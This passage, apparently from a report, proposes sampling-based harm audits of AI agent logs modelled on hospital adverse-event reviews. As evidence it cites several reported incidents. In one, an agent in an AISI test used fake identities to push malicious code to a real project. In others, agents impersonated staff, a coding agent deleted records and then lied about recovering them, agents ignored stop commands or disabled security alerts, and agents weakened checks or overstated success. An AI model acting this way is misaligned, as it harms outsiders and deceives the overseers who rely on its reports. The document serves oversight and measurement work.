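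Anthropic can follow entire sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent. It used 500,000 of them to compare how often Claude paused to ask a question with how often people interrupted it. The company could also sample Claude Code sessions for a harm review, although the result would apply almost entirely to software work.

### Developers' monitoring of their own agents

Developers also monitor the agents they run themselves. METR credits OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use with revealing relevant incidents, and Anthropic has said it will expand its continuous monitoring of test transcripts.

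Unlike an audit, this monitoring is meant to help a developer notice a dangerous action in time to stop it. The developer can do that without knowing how many sessions took place or what share of incidents the monitor catches. Without those figures, a rise in reported incidents might mean only that the monitoring had improved.

Anthropic's search of its hacking tests in July 2026 found 6 break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about 4 in every 100,000. Those six runs were not independent, because four of them affected the same organisation. The made-up company in the exercise had the same name as that organisation's real website. In total, the six runs affected three organisations.

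### The 122 runs

The closest thing to a harm rate for agents comes from another set of hacking tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges on two cyber ranges (simulated computer networks). On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 runs.

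In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 seems to have mistaken the project for part of its challenge. It created fake identities to vouch for its code and messaged the project's maintainers, one of whom refused the code. The programmer Simon Willison, who reproduces a diagram of the attack from AISI's technical report, writes in *Incident Report* (2026) that a member of the public who was suspicious of the code tested it, which briefly gave the agent access to that person's isolated environment.

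Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. The 19 actions amount to 15.6 per 100 runs. The two figures differ because some runs had more than one of these actions, just as some patients in the London hospital study had more than one injury.

Both figures count unsanctioned actions, whether or not anyone came to harm. AISI says its investigation has not identified any real-world harm from them, so the count of agent harm events would be zero. Zero events in 122 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent under the same conditions. But AISI also says some of the actions had a limited real-world effect. If reviewers counted the time maintainers lost dealing with the malicious code as harm, the count would no longer be zero. A harm audit would have to decide in advance whether such minor cases count, as the hospital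 studies had to with heel sores and drug rashes.

The confidence interval is too narrow because it assumes the runs were independent. AISI explains that most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by one agent, and that later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left behind. If this dependence halved the effective number of runs, the interval would widen to about 3.6 to 17.8 per cent.

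The rate also differed widely between models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. The other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the 17 must have come from the other nine of the ten affected runs. Unsanctioned actions therefore occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 per cent), 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3 per cent) and none of the 44 with the other five models. If AISI had used Mythos 5 for a larger share of the runs, the overall rate would probably have been higher, even with no change in any model.

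Moreover, AISI examined these 122 runs because an alarm had gone off in one of them. This is like calculating a hospital's injury rate from the one ward where a scandal was just uncovered. Even if the count includes every patient on the ward, the ward was not chosen at random. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. A rate across all of them would be fairer and probably lower.

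The 8.2 per cent figure is not a rate for ordinary use. AISI asked the agents to solve hacking challenges, gave them open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. It did not tell them to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules, and AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks encourage models to break the rules. Some agents behaved the same way with the correct instructions, so the error does not explain all of the behaviour.

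These conditions all make attacks on outsiders more likely than in an office. But the rate of harm in ordinary use could be higher than 8.2 per cent, because the tests gave agents little opportunity to cause everyday harm. No agent on a cyber range could refund the wrong customer or delete a colleague's files. An agent in a business may have access to both payments and files, and its mistakes could be far more common than attacks.

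AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's rate of 4 in 100,000, even though both come from hacking tests and Mythos 5 was involved in both. The rates differ partly because AISI counted attempts, while Anthropic counted only runs in which a model gained access to an organisation's systems. Few of AISI's cases, perhaps none, would count under Anthropic's rule. The denominators also differ. Anthropic included every run in which a model could have reached the internet, and in many of those runs the model may never have tried. As with the hospital rates, the ratio does not measure how much more dangerous one set of agents was.

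The table gives each review's answers to the questions at the start of this section. Only Anthropic's study of tool calls drew a random sample from ordinary use, and it did not count harm.

| Review | Logs | Screening and judgement | Check on the judgement | What counted | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues (MAST) | 1,642 traces from seven frameworks | A language model labelled the traces | Kappa of 0.77 between the model and experts | 14 types of task failure | Traces |
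| Who&When | Failed runs from 127 systems | Experts labelled each run | Best automated method matched the experts on 53.5% of agents and 14.2% of steps | The responsible agent and the step of its error | Failed runs |
| CAISI, cheating | Its own test runs | Three language models scored each run | Average confidence of at least 5 out of 10 | Cheating | Test runs |
| AISI, cheating | Its own hacking tests | A language model read each run | Comparison with cheating that people had found | Attempted cheating | Test runs |
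| Anthropic, tool calls | 998,481 random calls from its public API | Claude rated each call, with no screen | Partial validation against internal data | Risk, human involvement and irreversible actions (0.8%) | Tool calls |
| Anthropic, July search | 141,006 hacking test runs with possible internet access | The company searched the transcripts | Staff later found a fourth incident, and a wider scan after that found no others as severe | Unauthorised access to real organisations (6 runs) | Test runs |
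| AISI, incident | All 122 runs of one evaluation | Automated scans and expert reading | METR is to carry out an independent review | Unsanctioned actions on the live internet (19 actions in 10 runs) | Test runs |

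## Carrying out a harm audit of agent logs

A harm audit would draw a random sample of sessions from ordinary use and have experts judge whether the agent had harmed anyone. Groups that review agent logs have done each of these things, but apparently never both in one study. The six steps below are a proposal for combining them, adapted from the hospital method. Nobody has yet tested the steps as a whole. As a running example, suppose a software company operates refund agents for several hundred shops, and these agents complete a million sessions a year.

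### Incident reports as an alternative

Many people who want to learn from AI failures favor incident reporting instead of log audits. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that pre-release audits may not prevent every incident, because models can show unexpected abilities in use and people apply them in so many fields. This is a good reason to watch agents after release, and auditing their logs is another way to do that.

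In *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, Neely (2026) argues that voluntary reports already do much of a regulator's work. In October 2026 a testing firm, Trajectory Labs, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents attacked the live website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. Nobody was harmed, and both organisations published full accounts although no regulator required it. Neely compares this to 19th-century insurers, who paid for Lloyd's Register because they needed to know which ships were likely to sink. But an insurer also needs to know how many ships sailed, and incident reports don't give the equivalent figure for agents, which is the total number of runs.

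OpenAI introduced its own scheme in September 2026 with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case, and the company aims to publish the simplest cases within six business days, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's warning that its first six reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs".

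Some direct evidence suggests that public incident counts are a poor guide to trends. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues used a public incident database to infer which phase of a six-phase life cycle self-driving car incidents had reached. They then compared the result with reports that companies must file in California. The two agreed barely more than expected by chance, with a kappa of 0.062. In hospitals, voluntary reports similarly captured only a tiny share of the harm that trigger-tool reviewers found.

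Incident reports are better for explaining why an agent misbehaved. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with enough access to run the models involved and analyse their training data. A random sample of logs might contain no case serious enough to justify that effort. However, existing incident reports have a weakness that a log audit avoids. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that they rely largely on public information, which leaves out the agent's reasoning and browser history.

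An audit is also impossible where nobody holds the logs. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) call for independent incident reporting on open models, which people can download and run on their own computers. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that such models could power a worm, a program that spreads from device to device. No auditor could draw a random sample of sessions scattered over thousands of private machines, so reports from victims may be the only evidence of harm from these agents.

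### Step 1: Choose the population and the unit

The auditors first state which sessions the rate covers, such as every session that the company's refund agents completed in 2026. They should count tests separately. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed serious incidents between 21 July and 4 August 2026. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* reports that none of these happened in ordinary commercial use. If harm occurred in 5 per cent of tests and 0.1 per cent of ordinary sessions, an increase in tests from 1 to 10 per cent of all sessions would raise the pooled rate from about 0.15 to 0.59 per cent, even though neither kind of session had become more dangerous.

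The unit can be a session, a task or a user. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, uses AI in hospitals to show how much this choice matters. One could divide the harms by the number of outputs the AI produces, clinical decisions it informs, or patient visits in which it is active. Each gives a different rate for the same harms.

If a refund agent handles 200 requests in one session and pays the wrong person in five of them, the harm rate is 100 per cent of sessions but 2.5 per cent of tasks. Sessions suit reviewers because harm can build up over many steps. But if a new model handles 400 requests in a session instead of 200, the number of harms per session will rise even if it makes mistakes no more often per request. Counting by task avoids this, though reviewers then have to decide where each task begins and ends. A rate per user would be the most useful to an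 insurer, but the company would have to link sessions and identify people. The best compromise is probably to sample sessions and record how many tasks each one contained, so that auditors can publish rates per session and per task.

Sessions from the same shop resemble one another because they share instructions and an order database, so the auditors should spread the sample over many shops. Hospital studies benefit from including more hospitals for the same reason.

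Auditors who want to compare models may need to oversample the newer ones. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026), which examines what agents do after an error, started from 1,917 episodes in a simulated set of apps, 1,403 from models released before 2025 and 514 from newer models. The study drew 100 episodes at random from each group. Each sampled episode therefore represents about 14 episodes in the older group and about five in the newer one, and an overall rate would have to weight the two groups by their original size.

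### Step 2: Define harm

A refund agent that pays the wrong customer has caused actual harm. If the bank rejects the payment, the mistake is a near miss. If the agent pays the right customer without the required manager's approval, it has breached its instructions but may have harmed nobody. Auditors should record all three separately. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, a security vendor's list, similarly separates harm that someone suffered from harm that a researcher showed to be possible.

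Policy breaches can be far more common than harm. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a study of web agents that managed code repositories and online shopping under a written safety policy. The agents violated the policy in nearly 40 per cent of the tasks they completed successfully.

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which covers 8,600 sessions, comes closest to providing a misconduct rate from real work. In the public part of the data, about 1.9 per cent of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening a check on its work, and 1.8 per cent contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.0 and 0.1 per cent. The difference between the two sources is a reason not to apply either set of rates to agents in general.

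Unlike a harm audit, Transluce's rules rate misconduct, which they treat as severe if it is either flagrant or consequential. An agent that invents a test result can therefore get a severe rating even if the result misleads nobody for long. Under the same rules, the judge must not rate an honest mistake as severe. A refund agent that misreads an order number and pays a stranger $5,000 has made an honest mistake, but the customer is still without the money. Hospital researchers separated injury from negligence for this reason, and a harm audit should do the same.

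*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* uses a more mechanical definition, in which an action is harmful if it changes something the task did not allow the agent to change. A reviewer can judge this by comparing snapshots of the system before and after. The study separately records whether a violation remains at the end. The definition works well in a simulation, but in a real shop a forbidden change may hurt nobody, and a permitted one may hurt someone if the shop's data are wrong. Snapshots would still be valuable evidence if the company kept them.

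An audit also needs a minimum severity for harm, as the hospital definition does by requiring a longer stay or disability. One option is to count harm only if someone lost money, data or access, or if it took more than an hour to fix. A lower threshold would catch more of the small losses that add up across a million sessions, but reviewers would probably disagree about them more often. Reviewers can record milder harm under a separate grade, as users of the trigger tool do.

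The auditors have to decide how long to wait for harm to appear. They could count harm that came to light within 90 days of the session and sample only sessions at least 90 days old. In the Australian Medicare breach, almost 12 weeks passed between the agent's intrusion and OpenAI's message to the affected agency. Auditors who relied on hearing from the victim would have missed that case with a 60-day limit.

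An audit should count each event in the session where the agent caused it. New York's rule of counting injuries by when they were discovered suited hospital records, but an agent's log is best at recording what the agent did.

### Step 3: Screen every session

Computers can check a million logs against a fixed list at modest cost. The list below adapts the hospital criteria that have a counterpart in agent logs.

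| Screening criterion | Closest hospital criterion |
|---|---|
| A person reverses or redoes the agent's work | Unplanned return to the operating theatre |
| The agent deletes or overwrites data without a backup | Injury to an organ during surgery |
| Someone starts another session to repair the first | Unplanned readmission |
| A person stops the agent, or it continues after a command to stop | Unplanned transfer to intensive care |
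| A connected system fails or raises a security alert during the session or within a day | Cardiac or respiratory arrest |
| An affected person complains, disputes a payment or threatens a claim | Dissatisfaction, or signs of a lawsuit |
| The agent uses a system, password or data outside its assignment | None |
| The agent disables or bypasses a check on its work | None |
| The final report contradicts the tool outputs | None |
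| Any other undesirable outcome | Any other undesirable outcome |

*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) collects cases that show several of these signs. A coding agent from the company Replit deleted 1,206 records of business executives while an entrepreneur was building software with it. It fabricated about 4,000 users to cover the damage and falsely told him that the data could not be recovered. A researcher at Meta repeatedly told an agent to stop deleting her email, but it continued until she shut it down. At Amazon, a coding tool deleted and rebuilt a cloud environment, causing a 13-hour outage.

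Complaints alone would be a poor way to screen logs for harm. timetobuildbob's *170 Incidents Later*, a blog about a single agent, reports that the agent's user had flagged 73 per cent of 15 infrastructure failures but only 13 per cent of 154 incidents that came from the model's behaviour. This is weak evidence because it comes from one user, but people plausibly notice a crashed service more readily than a slightly wrong message.

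A screen that checks one action at a time will also miss harm that depends on a combination of facts. In the tests that *SEAM* (2026) describes, an agent might book a 40 °C session for a group when information on a separate page about one guest makes that booking dangerous. No single page contains both facts. Annotators who saw one page at a time flagged 2 of the 144 pages that came only from the harmful versions and 3 of the 144 that came only from the harmless ones, so they could not use single pages to tell the versions apart.

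A language model could read whole sessions for such combinations, alongside fixed searches for deletions, disputes and alerts. Dubois and colleagues suggest that auditors could also try signs such as tool errors, runs that nearly reach a message limit, and successful runs with suspiciously few steps. A pilot should measure how strongly each criterion predicts harm, as the Australian study did, because some plausible signs will be useless.

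A model used as a reviewer may share the blind spots of the agent it judges. If both accept a false claim that a payment went through, the session will look harmless. Using a different developer's model helps a little. Transluce used Claude Opus 5 as the judge and had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against cases that Claude had rated severe. That can remove false alarms, but it cannot find harm that Claude overlooked. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) had people check a sample of the logs that an automated reader had flagged. This tests whether the flags are right, but not whether the reader missed anything in the logs it didn't flag.

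People can check for kinds of harm that the model misses by reading a random sample of the sessions that the screen did not flag, without seeing the model's verdict. They will find such harm in these sessions unless they miss it too.

### Why a simple random sample is not enough

If harm occurs in 1 session in 10,000, a random sample of 30,000 sessions will contain three cases on average, but it has a 5 per cent chance of containing none. Auditors who find no harm in such a sample can therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the software company could still have 100 harmful sessions a year. Even at 20 minutes a session, reading the sample would take 10,000 hours, or more than five years of one person's work.

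Even if the company already monitors every session, it still needs to audit a sample, because the number of alarms is not a harm rate. Hospitals have also moved toward monitoring every record. *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records* (Musy, Ausserhofer and colleagues, 2018) reviews systems that search all electronic records for triggers and may let staff intervene in time. Such monitoring is worth having whatever an audit finds.

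False alarms can greatly inflate the count of a rare harm in agent logs, as they can in reviews of rare injuries. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a labeller wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless cases but still nearly doubles the count of a violation that occurs in 0.1 per cent of all cases.

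Statisticians have ways to correct for a monitor's errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set of expert verdicts with a much larger set from a language model, using estimates of how often the model is wrong in each direction. Those estimates are hard to get when harm is rare. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested several corrections in simulations where 10 to 90 per cent of cases were positive and people labelled up to about 200 of 2,000. If only 0.1 per cent were positive, a random sample of 200 cases would have an 18 per cent chance of including at least one positive.

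A better approach is to use the monitor to guide which records people review. Dobi and colleagues do this at Pinterest, the image-sharing site, to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Items that many people saw, or that a model scores as risky, have a higher chance of entering the daily sample. A small constant in the formula gives every other item some chance of selection. The analysis then weights each sampled item to account for its chance of selection, as the New York investigators did with their records. The risk score is never used to decide whether an item breaks the rules. Pinterest has run the system daily for over a year, and its estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports.

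*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains why a poor score does not bias such an estimate. The score only sorts the cases into groups. People then examine a random sample from each group, and the analysis weights each group by its true size. A poor score makes the estimate less precise but not biased, so auditors can use a model they don't fully trust.

### A two-phase example

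The simplest version has two groups, flagged and unflagged. The numbers here are invented. The screen flags 20,000 of the company's million sessions. Experts read 2,000 of the flagged sessions, chosen at random, and 4,000 of the unflagged ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, no session contains more than one event.

| | Flagged | Unflagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
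| Sessions read | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Events found | 100 | 2 | 102 |
| Sessions that each one read represents | 10 | 245 | |
| Estimated events | 1,000 | 490 | 1,490 |
| 95% confidence interval | About 800 to 1,200 | About 60 to 1,770 | |

The estimated harm rate is 1,490 in a million, or 0.15 per cent. The screen's sensitivity is 1,000 out of 1,490, or 67 per cent. Dividing the 102 events by the 6,000 sessions read would give 1.7 per cent, more than 11 times the estimated rate, because the experts deliberately read a disproportionate number of suspicious sessions.

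Most of the uncertainty comes from the two events the experts found among the unflagged sessions. The total would fall to 1,245 if they had found one and rise to 1,735 if they had found three. If the 1,000 flagged events are taken as exact, the interval for the unflagged part means the true rate could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.28 per cent, and the screen's sensitivity anywhere from 94 to 36 per cent. These ranges would be wider if both events came from one shop with a faulty order database, because the events would not be independent.

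A single false report among the unflagged sessions would add 245 events to the total. The experts should therefore check reports from these sessions especially carefully and, if possible, ask the affected shop to confirm them.

The direct way to narrow the range is to read more unflagged sessions. If the experts read 16,000 of them and found eight events, the estimate would still be 490, but the interval would shrink to about 210 to 970. The company could also improve the screen, or group the unflagged sessions by risk and read more of those where the agent moved money or deleted files.

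Two-phase sampling estimates the overall rate about as precisely as a simple random sample of 11,500 sessions would, with about half the reading. The gain is limited because the screen misses a third of the harm, which is no easier to find than it would be without the screen. The larger benefit is that the experts have 102 events to study. A random sample of 6,000 sessions would have produced about nine, too few to show what kinds of harm occur or why.

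*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes a way for auditors to combine human ratings of some sessions with a model's ratings of all of them. The model's average rating is the first estimate, which the auditors adjust using the weighted differences between the model's ratings and the human ratings in the sessions that both rated. An accurate model can reduce the number of sessions people need to read. But when harm is rare and the model misses much of it, the adjustment depends on a handful of cases.

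### Step 4: Judge cause and responsibility

Two experts in the task's field should read each selected session independently. For the refund agents, these might be people who have run payments for a shop, and for a coding agent they would be software engineers. A third expert settles disagreements without knowing how the first two voted. An audit with only one reader per session would be cheaper but, as in the British pilot, could not measure agreement between readers.

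*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* gives an idea of the agreement to expect. Its two sets of verdicts on whether the agent had acted harmfully matched in 169 of 200 episodes. The kappa was 0.63, similar to the best hospital results. If the two sets found harm about equally often, these figures imply that about three in ten episodes involved harm. Agreement may be lower in ordinary use, where harm is much rarer and nobody has written down exactly what the task allows.

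The experts should read the agent's reasoning last, because it can mislead them. They then score causation on the six-point hospital scale, using its usual cutoff of 4. The auditors keep the scores below 4 so they can recalculate the results later.

Responsibility is harder to assign than in a hospital, because an agent acts on someone's instruction through software that someone else may have built. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled the security alerts. The instruction was ambiguous, the agent read it too broadly, and the software let it switch off the alerts.

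Reviewers can ask separately, for the agent, the instruction and the software, whether the harm would have happened if that one part had been sound. This is simpler than dividing the blame into percentages, such as 50 for the agent, 30 for the software and 20 for the instruction, which look precise but which two experts would seldom agree on. The answer can be no for all three parts, as it arguably is in the Slack case. RadarFirst's *Q3 White paper PART III Special Considerations Causality and Severity* (2026) recommends starting with this "but-for" test, which lawyers use, and then asking whether the AI materially contributed to harm that it did not cause alone. The second question matters when two faults would each have been enough to cause the harm, because the but-for test then identifies neither as a cause.

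A user's approval should not automatically shift responsibility away from the agent. Huang imagines a record with 47 approvals, each for a reasonable step, in which nobody was asked about the overall result. The experts also need to know what the software permitted at the time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* recommends that a separate layer of software, rather than the model's reasoning, make and record each access decision.

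Faults in the surrounding software may be common. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports serious design errors in one agent's software that were found only when its logs were analysed after testing. Auditors who blamed the model for every such failure would recommend replacing the wrong part. The main rate should still include harm from all three sources, because a customer who loses $60 is no better off if the software was at fault. Auditors can also report a second rate that counts only the harm a sound agent would have avoided.

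### Step 5: Follow up outside the log

For every suspected event, the auditors should look for records that the agent could not write, such as payment disputes, support tickets, backups and the affected system's own logs. *SEAM* scores harm in its tests entirely from the server logs of a simulated booking service, which record each confirmed booking and the people in it. A program checks each booking against the rule for the hazard being tested, so the score doesn't depend on the agent's account or a language model's rating.

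If auditors follow up only the suspected events, they can correct false reports and establish how severe the harm was, but they cannot find harm that left no sign in the log. To find that harm, they also have to contact people from a random sample of apparently harmless sessions. They could ask customers a neutral question, such as whether they received the right refund.

Following up 500 customers, each from a different harmless-looking session, would reveal a common hidden problem, such as refunds that never arrive, but not a rare one. If all 500 say that nothing went wrong, hidden harm could still affect up to about 0.6 per cent of sessions. In a million sessions that is up to about 6,000, four times the estimate from the logs. Some customers won't reply, and those who lost money may be more likely to reply, which would push the measured rate up.

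Anyone affected should also hear about the harm promptly, even if the audit is unfinished. After its own incident, AISI worked with the software platform GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify affected users, according to Mondaq. An audit agreement should set a deadline for notification, because the company under audit has a reason to delay.

Some harm is too diffuse to detect by reviewing single sessions. Santoro points out that AI may make hiring more efficient on average while disparities by race and gender persist. An expert who reads the log of one rejected application may find the decision defensible. Detecting the disparity requires a statistical study that compares outcomes between groups across thousands of applicants. The audit can also miss delayed harm. If a coding agent leaves a security flaw that criminals exploit two years later, the attack falls outside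 the 90-day window. The experts can record the flaw as a near miss, but the harm rate will not include it.

### Step 6: Report several rates

A single rate of 0.15 per cent would not distinguish a delayed refund from an emptied account. The experts might grade the 102 events as follows.

| Severity | Flagged events | Unflagged events | Estimated rate per 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: fully put right within a day | 70 | 2 | 119 |
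| Serious: a longer disruption or a substantial loss | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Grave: permanent loss, or injury to a person | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The last row again shows the problem of rare harm. The review found no grave events in 4,000 unflagged sessions, but there could still be up to about 735 among all 980,000 unflagged sessions. The rate of grave events could therefore be as high as about 80 per 100,000, rather than the estimated 5, and the report should print that upper limit next to the estimate.

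Auditors can use incident reports to test the screen. If the company knows of 12 grave events from complaints and security alerts, the auditors can check how many of the sessions involved were flagged by the screen. If it flagged 11 of the 12, it probably misses few grave events of the kind that people notice. For a fair test, the auditors must leave out the criteria that use complaints and alerts, since those would flag all 12 sessions automatically.

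The auditors should publish near misses and breaches of instructions in separate tables, along with the number of sessions whose logs were missing or too incomplete to judge. They should also give rates for different groups of users. Santoro argues for this in healthcare, where an average could conceal harm concentrated among patients of one race or insurance status. With only 102 events, though, if users were split into more than a few groups, the differences between them would mostly be due to chance.

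### Keeping up with new models

If two experts each spend 20 minutes on every session, reviewing 6,000 sessions takes 4,000 hours of work. A team of six would need more than four months, and by then the company may have replaced the model. The review would take even longer if the sessions involve days of agent work.

The outside teams now entering AI companies are about that size. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have similar access at Anthropic and can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell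 of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit such a company. In his experience, auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to examine, but their work gives no real assurance about the rest.

Krell's criticism is right about auditors who read whatever reaches them first. It applies less to a random sample, because every session had a known chance of selection and the confidence interval shows the sampling error. The precision of a simple random sample is nearly the same whether the company ran a million sessions or a hundred million, because it depends almost entirely on the number of sessions people read. But six people could complete only about one audit of this size per assignment, for one kind of work, and would have little time for anything else.

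Hospitals handle the same tension by using different methods for different purposes. *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?* notes that researchers mostly use the Harvard method for studies, while hospitals use the Global Trigger Tool to track their own rates over time. An AI company could commission one large audit as a baseline, then read a few hundred sessions a month using the same criteria. The monthly samples would be too small to measure grave harm, but a year of them combined would show whether minor harm was rising. Each quarter, reviewers should also rejudge some of the same earlier sessions, without knowing which they are, to show whether they have become stricter or more lenient.

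Even a fast audit may not show that a new model is safer than the old one, because customers may give the new model harder work. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty with its own monitoring and tries to reduce it by having different models continue real conversations from the same point, while another language model simulates the tools' replies. This gives each model the same work and takes far less time than waiting for harm to occur. Because the simulated tools can't hurt anyone, the comparison measures what the models would attempt rather than the harm they cause. A model that notices the simulation may also behave differently. The auditors could use this comparison to decide whether a new model needs a fresh audit at once or can wait for the next monthly samples.
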